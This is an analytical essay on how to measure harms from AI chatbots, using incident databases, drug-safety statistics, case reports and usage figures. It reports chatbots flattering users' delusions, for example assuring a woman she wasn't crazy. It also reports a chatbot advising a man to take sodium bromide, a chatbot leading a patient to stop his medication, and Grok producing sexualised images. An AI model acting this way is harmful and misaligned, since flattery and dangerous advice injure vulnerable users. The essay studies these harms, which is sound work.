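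Counts of drug reaction reports have the same problem. Reports of serious reactions to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Growth in prescribing can't explain a rise that large. More dangerous drugs, sicker patients or better reporting could, but you can't tell which from the reports alone.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) attributes a surge in AI incidents to wider deployment and use, and suggests that current approaches to prevention may be falling short. If the aim is to limit total harm, a real surge would be a failure, whatever its cause. But it would not show that the products had become more dangerous.

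Mengesha and colleagues defend comparisons over time by arguing that a stable bias cancels out. If people reported one event in 1,000 in both years, a doubling of reports would mean a doubling of harmful outputs. But a stable reporting rate is hard to accept for chatbots in a period when lawsuits and news coverage have made the public much more aware of possible harms. In its own estimates for self-harm conversations, the team uses the databases only to set a minimum, which is a sensible use for a report count. They argue that even a database with some duplicates probably understates most kinds of harm because under-reporting is so extensive.

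### What analysts have found in incident collections

A minimum count does little to show which harms matter most, which is what many analysts want to learn from these collections. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) has the largest recent collection about children, with 1,331 coded incidents that harmed people under 18 or plausibly could have. About 86% came from the OECD monitor and the rest from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. The collection covers all kinds of AI, including a school's weapons detector that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, so the total is not a count of chatbot incidents.

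The most commonly reported harms to individual children concerned their dignity and how AI depicted them (475 incidents). Of these, 316 involved sexualised depictions and 131 sexual exploitation. Psychological harms came second with 409, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Jiao and colleagues warn that these numbers reflect what surfaces in public reporting, not how often children are harmed. A fake nude picture of a classmate is visible, dated evidence, and parents, police and journalists recognise it as harmful. But a child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot without any event that someone could report. A school or regulator therefore can't use the ranking to determine which problem affects more children.

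The team also recorded what went wrong in each case, attributing 779 incidents mainly to the way people or organisations deployed and governed a system, and only 196 to a technical failure of the model. They conclude that testing models cannot alone anticipate the kinds of harm most often documented for children. The examples support that conclusion better than the numbers do. The girls whose classmates faked nude pictures of them in a Spanish town had never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at its users would have identified them as children at risk. But coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, and the team calls those results provisional. News stories also rarely contain enough technical detail to diagnose a fault in a model, so coders may record a governance failure or misuse instead. All the accounts came through journalists, litigants, regulators or companies rather than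 directly from children.

Merging databases removes some double counting but not the selection bias. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three databases, dropped OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, and treated an event and its later lawsuits as one incident. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016. They compared 1,901 of these with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them, so the public record of AI incidents consists almost entirely of what people outside the companies found out.

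Richards and colleagues accept that sampling bias heavily affects the AI Incident Database's statistics, so they used it to study how companies, courts and legislators reacted to the incidents it contains, a use that suits the database better. Cases in which nobody knew who had made or deployed the system, mostly deepfakes, seemed to prompt the strongest demands for new laws. Such a finding can be informative even if the incidents are not representative, because it concerns what happened after they became public.

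### A reporting system for AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law requires a few leading developers to report catastrophic ones. Neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and many harms fall outside the laws' definitions of an incident.

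*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, Stanford University, 2025) recommends a broader system modelled on those for medicines, aviation and cybersecurity. Core AI developers would have to report certain severe events, and anyone could report lesser ones voluntarily. The mandatory list would start short to keep trivial reports from overwhelming the staff, who could extend it later. Legal protection for those who report promptly and honestly would encourage disclosure. NASA's aviation reporting system similarly offers pilots confidentiality and some immunity from penalties. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports, and adds reports from citizens.

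The designers of such a system have to specify which events people report, who reports them, how quickly, who sees the reports and what each report contains. Gailmard and colleagues leave the choice of individual fields to the designers. Jiao and colleagues suggest several for incidents involving children, such as the child's age band, the setting, and whether the child used the system or only appeared in its output. Other fields would help analysts detect the biases described above. If reports give the date of the event as well as the date of filing, analysts can tell whether a rise in reports comes from more harm or more publicity. They could identify a surge from law firms if reports recorded the reporter's role, and find duplicates if each report had a case number shared with the company and the police. Chatbot reports also need the model version and, where the user agrees to share it,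 a copy of the conversation.

A good form would not remove the other biases. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports cannot show the size of a risk without figures on use, and that people can report only what they recognise as an adverse event. The number of voluntary reports would still rise and fall with news coverage. Under mandatory reporting, a company can pass on only what it knows, and a chatbot's maker seldom learns what a user did after closing the app. A company that monitors its chatbot closely will also find more to report than one that doesn't, so ranking the two by report counts would make the closely monitored chatbot look more dangerous.

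## Looking for warning signs in reports, and checking them

A drug may have many reports simply because many people take it or because its manufacturer reports diligently. Drug-safety analysts therefore look at what the reports are about as well as how many there are. If liver damage makes up 10% of the reports on one drug and 1% of the reports on all others, that drug deserves a closer look however many people take it. This comparison, called disproportionality analysis, needs no usage figures, so it looks attractive for chatbots.

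### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose a consumer agency holds 2,200 complaints about chatbots, 200 of them about Product A.

| | Self-harm reports | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Other products | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides self-harm's share of Product A's reports by its share of the other products' reports. Those shares are 20% (40/200) and 5% (100/2,000), so the PRR is 4. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, which gives (40/160) / (100/1,900) = 4.75. The two ratios are close when the harm makes up a small share of every product's reports, and they differ more as that share grows.

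A high ratio can arise by chance when there are few reports, so analysts also calculate a confidence interval. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of a dangerous form of muscle breakdown, gives the usual formula:

95% interval = exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

Here a, b, c and d are the four counts in the table. Product A's interval runs from 3.2 to 7.1. If every cell had a tenth as many reports, the ROR would still be 4.75, but the interval would run from 1.3 to 17.

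*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by drug-safety researchers, lists the thresholds analysts use most often. With the ROR, they flag a product if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three (sometimes five) reports. With the PRR, they usually require a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square of at least 4. (Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what would be expected if product and harm were unrelated.) Product A passes easily, with a chi-square of about 66.

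These thresholds are conventions, and some researchers set stricter ones. The muscle-breakdown study required more than 100 reports per drug, so Product A, with 40, would not qualify. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that low thresholds give staff too many false alarms to review, while high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real reactions.

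Bayesian methods deal with small numbers in another way. They compare the observed number of reports with an expected number, and pull the result towards 1 when there is little evidence. Self-harm accounts for 140 of the agency's 2,200 complaints. If it had the same share of Product A's 200, we would expect 200 × 140 / 2,200, or 12.7 reports. The observed 40 is 3.1 times as many. (This is lower than the PRR because Product A's own reports count towards the expected number.)

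*Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* uses a simple form of shrinkage that adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. This hardly changes the ratio for Product A, which is still 3.1 (40.5/13.2). If a tiny product has one report of a harm where 0.05 were expected, the raw ratio is 20, but the adjusted ratio is only 2.7 (1.5/0.55). Forty reports where two were expected also give a raw ratio of 20, but the adjusted ratio falls only to 16. Analysts often express the adjusted ratio as its logarithm to base 2, called the information component, and flag a product when the lower end of its interval is above zero.

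### Why the ratio can move when the risk does not

Now suppose a television documentary about self-harm and Product A prompts 60 more people to report cases, some of them years old. Self-harm now makes up 100 of Product A's 260 reports, or 38%, and the PRR rises from 4 to 7.7, although the product is as safe as before. The ROR's interval is now 8.6 to 16.4, entirely above the old one. The interval accounts for chance but not for publicity, so a reader who relied on it would become more confident for no good reason.

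Publicity about a product changes its PRR only if it increases some types of complaint more than others. If the documentary had doubled every type of complaint about Product A, the agency would have 80 self-harm reports among 400, and the PRR would still be 4. The European Medicines Agency therefore considers changes in disproportionality less sensitive to general publicity about a product than changes in raw counts. But coverage of chatbots has often been about particular harms, such as suicide and delusions, so this advantage may not help much.

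Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If a billing error added 200 complaints about Product A's subscriptions, the 40 self-harm reports would be 10% of its 400 reports, and the PRR would fall to 2.

So a PRR of 4 does not mean that Product A's users are four times as likely to harm themselves. The European agency cites research in which disproportionality correlated with the relative risks found in population studies, but *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls the correlation weak. That review also criticizes the large number of papers that use these ratios to infer causes, estimate incidence or rank drugs by safety, which one critic named "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

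### What the method would need for chatbots

Nobody seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incident data. The calculation would take an afternoon, but the data are not yet suitable for it.

Analysts would first need a standard set of codes, which chatbot harms still lack. TIME reported that Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues had built a tool that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of harm and severity, but had not yet fully validated it. Medical devices already have such codes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports from an FDA database into 27 broad categories of device problem, one of which covers software. But the codes' usefulness depends on the quality of the reports, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that much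 of the information on AI devices in the same database was missing, vague or inaccurate.

Each report would also have to describe one person and one product, and appear only once. The AI Incident Database handles some cases this way, for example by gathering five reports about a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning into a single entry. But a June 2025 entry covers four named people, three groups of users and products from both OpenAI and Microsoft. An analyst would have to split that entry before assigning its parts to rows of the table.

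Finding a fair comparison group is harder still. The European agency's guidance assumes that the other products are diverse and that most are unrelated to the harm in question, which is reasonable for a database of thousands of drugs. But if the comparison group is five similar chatbots that all encourage delusions equally often, every ratio will be about 1 and nobody will see a signal. Adding games and social media apps might reveal the problem, but people may complain about those for different reasons. Products also have different users, so a companion app popular with lonely teenagers would probably have a larger share of self-harm reports than a coding assistant, even if both responded equally well. Comparing reports within age groups would help, and the European agency found age to be one of the most useful ways to divide drug reports, but small databases may have too few reports to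 divide.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a different comparison that needs only one product. They test whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the users. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but 30% of those reporting self-harm, three times their share of users. Teenagers' harms may be more likely to be reported. If they lead to at most twice as many reports per harm as the average, teenagers' true risk is at least 3/2, or 1.5, times the average.

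This method makes its assumption about reporting explicit, so a critic can dispute the factor of two and redo the calculation. In tests on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, it identified groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed them. But Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues of one-off AI accidents, because their method needs individual reports about a specific system. It also needs data on the make-up of the system's users, which for chatbots only the companies know in any detail.

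### From a signal to a cause

When a ratio crosses a threshold, reviewers look up whether the reaction is already known, then read the individual reports to see whether the patients have anything in common and whether the drug is a believable cause. They may still lack information, because the FDA's public files leave out the written narratives to protect patients' privacy. In chatbot cases, if the user or family shares the conversation, a reviewer can see what the chatbot wrote and when, which is far more than most drug reports contain.

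Reviewers often assign each case one of six categories from a system developed by the World Health Organization (WHO) and its monitoring centre in Uppsala. A case is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but an illness or another drug could also explain the event. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient improved in a plausible way after stopping the drug. To call a case "certain", reviewers normally also want a positive rechallenge, meaning the problem came back when the patient took the drug again. A case is "unlikely" if the timing makes a connection improbable and something else plausibly explains the event. The other two categories are for cases that lack the necessary information.

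Few drug cases reach the top category, "certain". Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found a positive rechallenge in only 6,228 of nearly 1.5 million US cases from 2024, or 0.4%. Their experts rated none of the 325 drug–event pairs they assessed in an initial sample as certain. In a first trial, the experts disagreed too much to continue and had to discuss how to read the criteria before trying again.

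The Naranjo scale replaces this overall judgement with ten scored questions. A total of nine or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, five to eight as "probable", one to four as "possible", and zero or less as "doubtful". An answer of "unknown" scores zero.

The table applies the scale to one of the best-known chatbot cases. Pierre and colleagues published it in 2025, and *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises it. A 26-year-old woman with depression and anxiety, who was taking stimulants, spent about two sleepless nights in intense conversation with GPT-4o. She came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative, and the chatbot assured her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. She later stopped the medication, kept using AI and relapsed.

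| Question, with "chatbot" in place of "drug" | Yes | No | Strict score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the use? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the event return when use resumed? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
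| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did its severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did an earlier exposure have a similar effect? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 2 (possible) | 5 (probable) |

The two scores differ in how they treat what happened when she stopped using the chatbot and then resumed. Antipsychotics and sleep could explain her recovery, and stopping antipsychotics could explain her relapse, so a strict scorer marks both answers as unknown. The case is "possible" on the WHO criteria either way, because sleep loss and stimulants offer another explanation. The strict score is safer because nobody can separate the chatbot's effect from those of the medication and lost sleep.

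This problem affects most psychiatric cases. Admission to hospital usually removes the chatbot, the stimulants and the sleepless nights all at once, and adds treatment, so recovery is weak evidence that any one of them caused the symptoms. Deliberately exposing a recovered patient to the chatbot again would be unethical. Timestamped logs could provide stronger evidence if they showed symptoms easing during an ordinary break, such as a week with a broken phone, and returning when chatbot use resumed.

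### What the published cases amount to

In some cases, whether a chatbot is a likely cause depends on which event one is trying to explain. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already psychotic when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so the chatbot is unlikely to have caused his psychosis. But it told him that all chemicals were poisons, and he stopped taking his tablets, so it may plausibly have caused the treatment to fail. He improved after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections, although they also helped him change his chatbot use and see more of other people.

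In other cases, the timing is consistent with a chatbot contribution, but there is also a strong rival explanation. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur. Her chat log went back three months before she reached hospital, and in it the chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also had a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, with confusion and a slight fever, so a physical illness could have contributed. For the man in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the rival cause is the substance use in his diagnosis. In both cases, the chatbot's contribution to the delusions can be classed as "possible".

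The man with bromide poisoning is a different case because the medical part of the explanation is strong. According to the summary by Abesadze and colleagues, he had no psychiatric history and became paranoid after replacing table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's advice, and bromide is a known cause of such symptoms. The remaining question is whether the chatbot's answer led him to take it, and the conversation itself is the best evidence for that.

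Unlike single case reports, clinical case series draw on a defined group of patients. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one US medical centre. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

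Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. The team suggests that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but clinicians may also ask new patients more about their habits. Twenty-four of the 28 interactions appeared in notes made after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, which is consistent with concerns about that model's sycophancy but also with the rapid growth in chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

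The US team found 28 patients, or 0.013% of those in care. The Danish study by Olsen and colleagues found 38 among about 54,000, or 0.07%. This roughly fivefold difference doesn't measure a difference in harm, because the Danish team also counted eating disorders, suicidality and other problems, while the US team counted only psychosis.

Tallies in the press and in reviews are harder to assess because they mix different kinds of evidence. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025) is a monitor entry about psychiatrists' reports of at least 12 hospitalisations and one death. Reviewers would need each patient's history to place these cases in a WHO category. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) logs the Danish study as an incident, with the explanation that chatbot use "directly led to" worse illness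 and suicides, although the study could not establish causality.

Abesadze and colleagues reviewed 35 publications, which they describe as cases. These include opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students, the Danish series of 38 patients and a review of 36 cases from the media. The total therefore does not correspond to any definite number of people, and someone who appears in both a case report and the press may be included twice. The collection is more useful for identifying recurring patterns, such as lost sleep, earlier psychiatric illness and very long conversations. Reviewers of new cases should ask about all three.

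### How many deaths to expect anyway

Even a perfect list of people who died after using a chatbot would not show that the chatbot raised their risk. Some users of any popular product will die by suicide. Observed-versus-expected analysis, which regulators use for vaccines, estimates how many deaths would have occurred without any effect from the product, and compares this with the number that did occur:

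expected deaths = number of users × background rate × length of the period

The WHO estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021, which is roughly 9 in every 100,000. For a chatbot with a billion users, that gives

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 expected deaths a year

or about 1,700 a week. If these people use the chatbot every week, nearly all of them will have used it within a week of their death. Some will have told it how they felt, since companies' own estimates suggest that many users in distress do so.

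The calculation assumes that the same billion people use the chatbot all year and that they die by suicide at the world's average rate. But rates differ several-fold between countries and age groups, and between men and women. Chatbot users may be younger than average, which would probably lower the expected number, or lonelier, which would raise it. Halving the rate would still leave 45,000 expected deaths.

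With about 90,000 deaths expected among the chatbot's users each year, a tally of 50 deaths linked to chatbots is compatible with the chatbot either raising or lowering its users' overall risk. If it raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 900 extra deaths a year, most of which might never be reported in the news. If it lowered the risk by 1% overall, there would be about 900 fewer deaths a year, but it could still have contributed to all 50 on the list. An outsider couldn't detect either effect by comparing total deaths with the expected number, because that number is uncertain by far more than 1%.

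The tally also cannot be used as the observed number. Dividing 50 by 90,000 would imply that the chatbot prevents more than 99.9% of suicides, which is absurd. The observed number has to include every death among users, whether or not anyone blamed the chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues likewise conclude that incident reports cannot measure harms this private, and recommend surveys and company data instead.

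A workable study would start with a group of known users. Suppose researchers link the accounts of 500,000 consenting users to death records for a year. At a rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people, they would expect 45. If they found 63, the ratio of observed to expected suicides would be 1.4, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1.8, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Distress might still explain the excess, so the researchers would need a background rate from similarly distressed people who used chatbots less.

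A short list of cases is much more informative when the expected number is close to zero. Bromide poisoning is now so rare that even one case following a chatbot's advice deserves investigation. Delusions about AI are less distinctive, because people have long built delusions around the technology of their time. Alongside their 28 patients, Bergson and colleagues found another 28 who had worked AI into a delusion but had no record of having used a chatbot.

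## Finding out how much use lies behind the count

To turn a count of harmful outputs into a rate, outsiders need to know how much people used the chatbot, and they seldom have a good figure. They also have to choose whether to measure use by users, conversations, messages, hours, or only the conversations in which the harm could have arisen. That choice can change which of two products has the higher rate.

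### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a general assistant produces 400 harmful outputs about self-harm in one month, and a companion app, whose users chat with an invented character, produces 300 in the same month.

| Denominator | Assistant's use | Companion app's use | Assistant's rate | Companion app's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 100,000 | 4 per 10,000 | 30 per 10,000 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 3 million | 40 per million | 100 per million |
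| Messages | 60 million | 90 million | 6.7 per million | 3.3 per million |
| Hours | 1 million | 2 million | 40 per 100,000 | 15 per 100,000 |
| Conversations in which the user mentions self-harm | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20 per 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 |

The companion app's count of harmful outputs is more than seven times the assistant's per user, but half the assistant's per message. Both figures are correct. The app's users spend 20 hours a month with it, compared with one hour for the assistant's users, and they bring up self-harm far more often. Each user is therefore more likely to see a harmful output, even though the app handles the subject better.

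A parent or health official will usually want the rate per user, because it shows how likely a person is to be exposed. But a user count is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. Public figures count Gemini's users by the month and ChatGPT's by the week, and a monthly count includes more people who open the app once and don't return. Dividing each product's incidents by its published figure would make Gemini's rate look too low relative to ChatGPT's.

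Messages are easy to count, but the number is easily inflated. If a chatbot ends every reply with a question, its users will send more messages, most of them harmless, and its rate of harmful outputs per message will fall even though users are no safer. Conversations vary in length, and some people keep one going for months. Hours of use suit harms that build up over time, such as lost sleep, but software can't easily distinguish a person who is reading from a tab left open.

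The rate of harmful outputs per conversation about self-harm comes closest to measuring how well a product responds. To calculate it, someone has to decide which conversations are about self-harm, and a harmful output in a conversation that began as homework help may be left out. The rate also doesn't show a product's part in creating the risk. If the companion's character often steers the talk towards despair, more conversations enter the denominator, and the product would lower its rate by handling most of them acceptably.

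Hospitals face the same choice when they report medication errors, which they usually count per 1,000 patient-days. Yun and van Zundert (2026), in *Beyond Human Error*, object that this treats every patient-day as equally risky and penalises units that give their patients more treatment. Some researchers prefer errors per 1,000 medication opportunities, which are roughly the times a patient is due a drug. Suppose that over 1,000 patient-days an intensive care unit gives 30 doses per patient-day and makes 300 errors, while an ordinary ward gives five doses per patient-day and makes 100 errors. The intensive care unit makes three times as many errors per patient-day, but only 10 per 1,000 doses against the ward's 20. The rate per dose is fairer to the nurses, but it would make a unit that gives patients drugs they don't need look safer, because every unnecessary dose given correctly lowers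 the rate.

How hospitals look for errors matters even more than the denominator. Yun and van Zundert cite a review in which direct observers found 0.95 errors per patient-day, while voluntary reporting found as few as 0.02, a nearly fiftyfold difference with the same denominator.

### What companies disclose

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

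These figures describe users' apparent condition, not the chatbot's behaviour, so they can supply a denominator for harmful outputs but not the number of those outputs. They also cover only a single week. The total for a year would be between 1.2 million people, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI has the records to narrow that range.

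OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts and that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so dividing one figure by the other would not give the number of such messages per user at risk.

No staff could read enough conversations to produce these estimates, so software has to do most of the sorting. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 healthy users, it would produce about 800,000 false cases among 800 million users, more than OpenAI's whole estimate for psychosis and mania.

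The figures also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. At the old rate of 0.15%, that would be at least 1.5 million people, but only if the new users resemble the old ones. Totals for all ages are also of limited use for interpreting tests that simulate 13-year-olds. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use.

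Companies' analyses of their own traffic show more about what people do with chatbots. The largest public one is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, including OpenAI staff. It reports that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. In a sample classified by software, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. But the sample excluded users who said they were under 18, who had opted out of having their messages used for training, or whom OpenAI had banned. All three groups matter to someone studying harm, and without minors, the study can't supply the shares needed to weight a test like Fake Friend.

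Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", meaning that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship. Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted messages, and they defined their categories differently, so the figures don't show that Claude's users are more inclined to confide in a chatbot than ChatGPT's. Anthropic's analysis tool also leaves out groups of conversations too small to describe without endangering someone's privacy, so rare harms are the most likely to be missed.

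### Conversations and figures from users

Some users donate their conversations to researchers. ChatGPT lets people download their chat history, and a history that covers months can show how a delusion or a habit developed. Researchers can also use a questionnaire to ask donors what happened after the chat ended. But donors are volunteers, and they may already have deleted the conversations that embarrass them most. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to invite a large random sample of users. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about three of 2,000 donors would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The study of delusional spirals recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them, which is a far more efficient way to find such conversations but doesn't produce a rate.

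Public datasets are larger. WildChat, released in 2024, contains a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who received free access in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models, mostly from a website where people try out and compare them. Both overrepresent enthusiasts and people willing to let strangers read their chats, and both record how people used models that are now obsolete. Journalists and researchers have also collected conversations that users made public through ChatGPT's sharing feature, but people tend to share what they find funny, useful or shocking.

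WildChat can still serve as a rough check on a company's figure. Yu and colleagues found that about 5 in 10,000 of its queries concerned self-harm, and OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts is also 5 in 10,000. This agreement is mild evidence that OpenAI's estimate is the right order of magnitude. It may be partly luck, because a student's question about suicide statistics would count toward the WildChat figure but not OpenAI's.

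Browser panels are groups of people who let a research firm record which websites they visit. Their main advantage is that they measure every product the same way, so they are better than companies' announcements for comparing market shares. But they usually record visits and time spent, not what people typed. A panel that tracks only desktop browsers also misses phone apps, and most panels include few children.

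Surveys reach people whatever product or device they use, and researchers can question teenagers directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. That autumn, the Pew Research Center found that 64% used AI chatbots of any kind. Companions are a type of chatbot, so the first figure could not be higher if the two surveys had measured the same thing. Common Sense Media asked about any past use, and some respondents may have counted an ordinary assistant as a companion. An analyst estimating harm per teenage user has to choose one of these figures, or a much lower one if only daily users count.

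### Counting Grok's images

Outsiders can measure Grok's real outputs directly from its public images on X, and at least four estimates appeared in January 2026. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Two others came from the New York Times and CCDH.

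| Estimate | Images examined | Period | What counted | Result | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, not a complete set | 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | None |
| Oh | One day's posts | 24 hours in the week of 5 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 an hour | None |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million images, 31 December to 8 January |
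| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million images in the same period |

Conger and colleagues took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. One AI model identified images of women, another classified them as sexual or not, and journalists checked a selection by hand. Conger and colleagues then applied the share from seven days to all nine days of the surge. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled this up to 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualised images*. A sample of 20,000 is far too small to give a total accurate to seven digits.

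The gap between 1.8 million and 3.0 million comes mainly from the teams' different definitions and labelling. Applying CCDH's 65% to the newspaper's 4.4 million images gives 2.9 million, so CCDH's slightly longer period adds only about 0.1 million. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so counting only women lowers Bouchaud's 53% to 43%, which is similar to the newspaper's result.

Oh's figure, which comes to about 161,000 sexualised images a day, is harder to reconcile with the others. According to TechSpot, she also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which would imply a total of about 190,000 images a day, but the newspaper's total averages nearly 490,000. She may not have captured every image, the day may have been unusually quiet, or the 85% may come from a different set of images.

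The estimates for children are much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire among 20,000, less than a third of CCDH's rate, but under a narrower definition and at an earlier date. Vergnolle wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (December 2026) that Grok had produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This presents the middle of an estimate as a minimum. It also treats CCDH's category, which included swimwear, as a legal one. Any number in the range would have justified the investigations that governments opened.

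People who repeat a count may also claim more than it measured. OECD's monitor describes all three million images as non-consensual. But according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so its total includes pictures that people requested of themselves and pictures of people who don't exist. Engadget also reports that CCDH used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, while a CCDH spokesperson describes the sample as "manually reviewed" in SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both could be true if people checked the tool's decisions.

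All these estimates use images as the denominator. None gives the number of people depicted, which is needed to count victims because users may have altered one woman's photograph a hundred times. Grok's output grew about fourteenfold during the surge, from 311,762 images in the preceding nine days. The estimates don't show how much the sexualised share rose, because Bouchaud's sample mixes the days before the surge with its first two days.

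X restricted Grok's public account during January. By 13 and 14 January the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's own app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures, which nobody outside the company could sample because users received them privately. The sharp fall on X is good evidence that the restrictions worked there, but some activity may have moved to the app and website.

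### Dividing incidents by usage

For most harms no public sample exists, so analysts have tried to use incident reports and general usage figures instead. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built an index of incidents and an index of usage, then divided the first by the second, aiming for a measure similar to road deaths per vehicle-mile.

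The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages figures for users, messages, business spending and the amount of text that models process. Each series equals 1 in 2023 where data for that year exist. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so the ratio of the first to the second had fallen by 80%, to about 0.2. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI systems are becoming more reliable per unit of usage.

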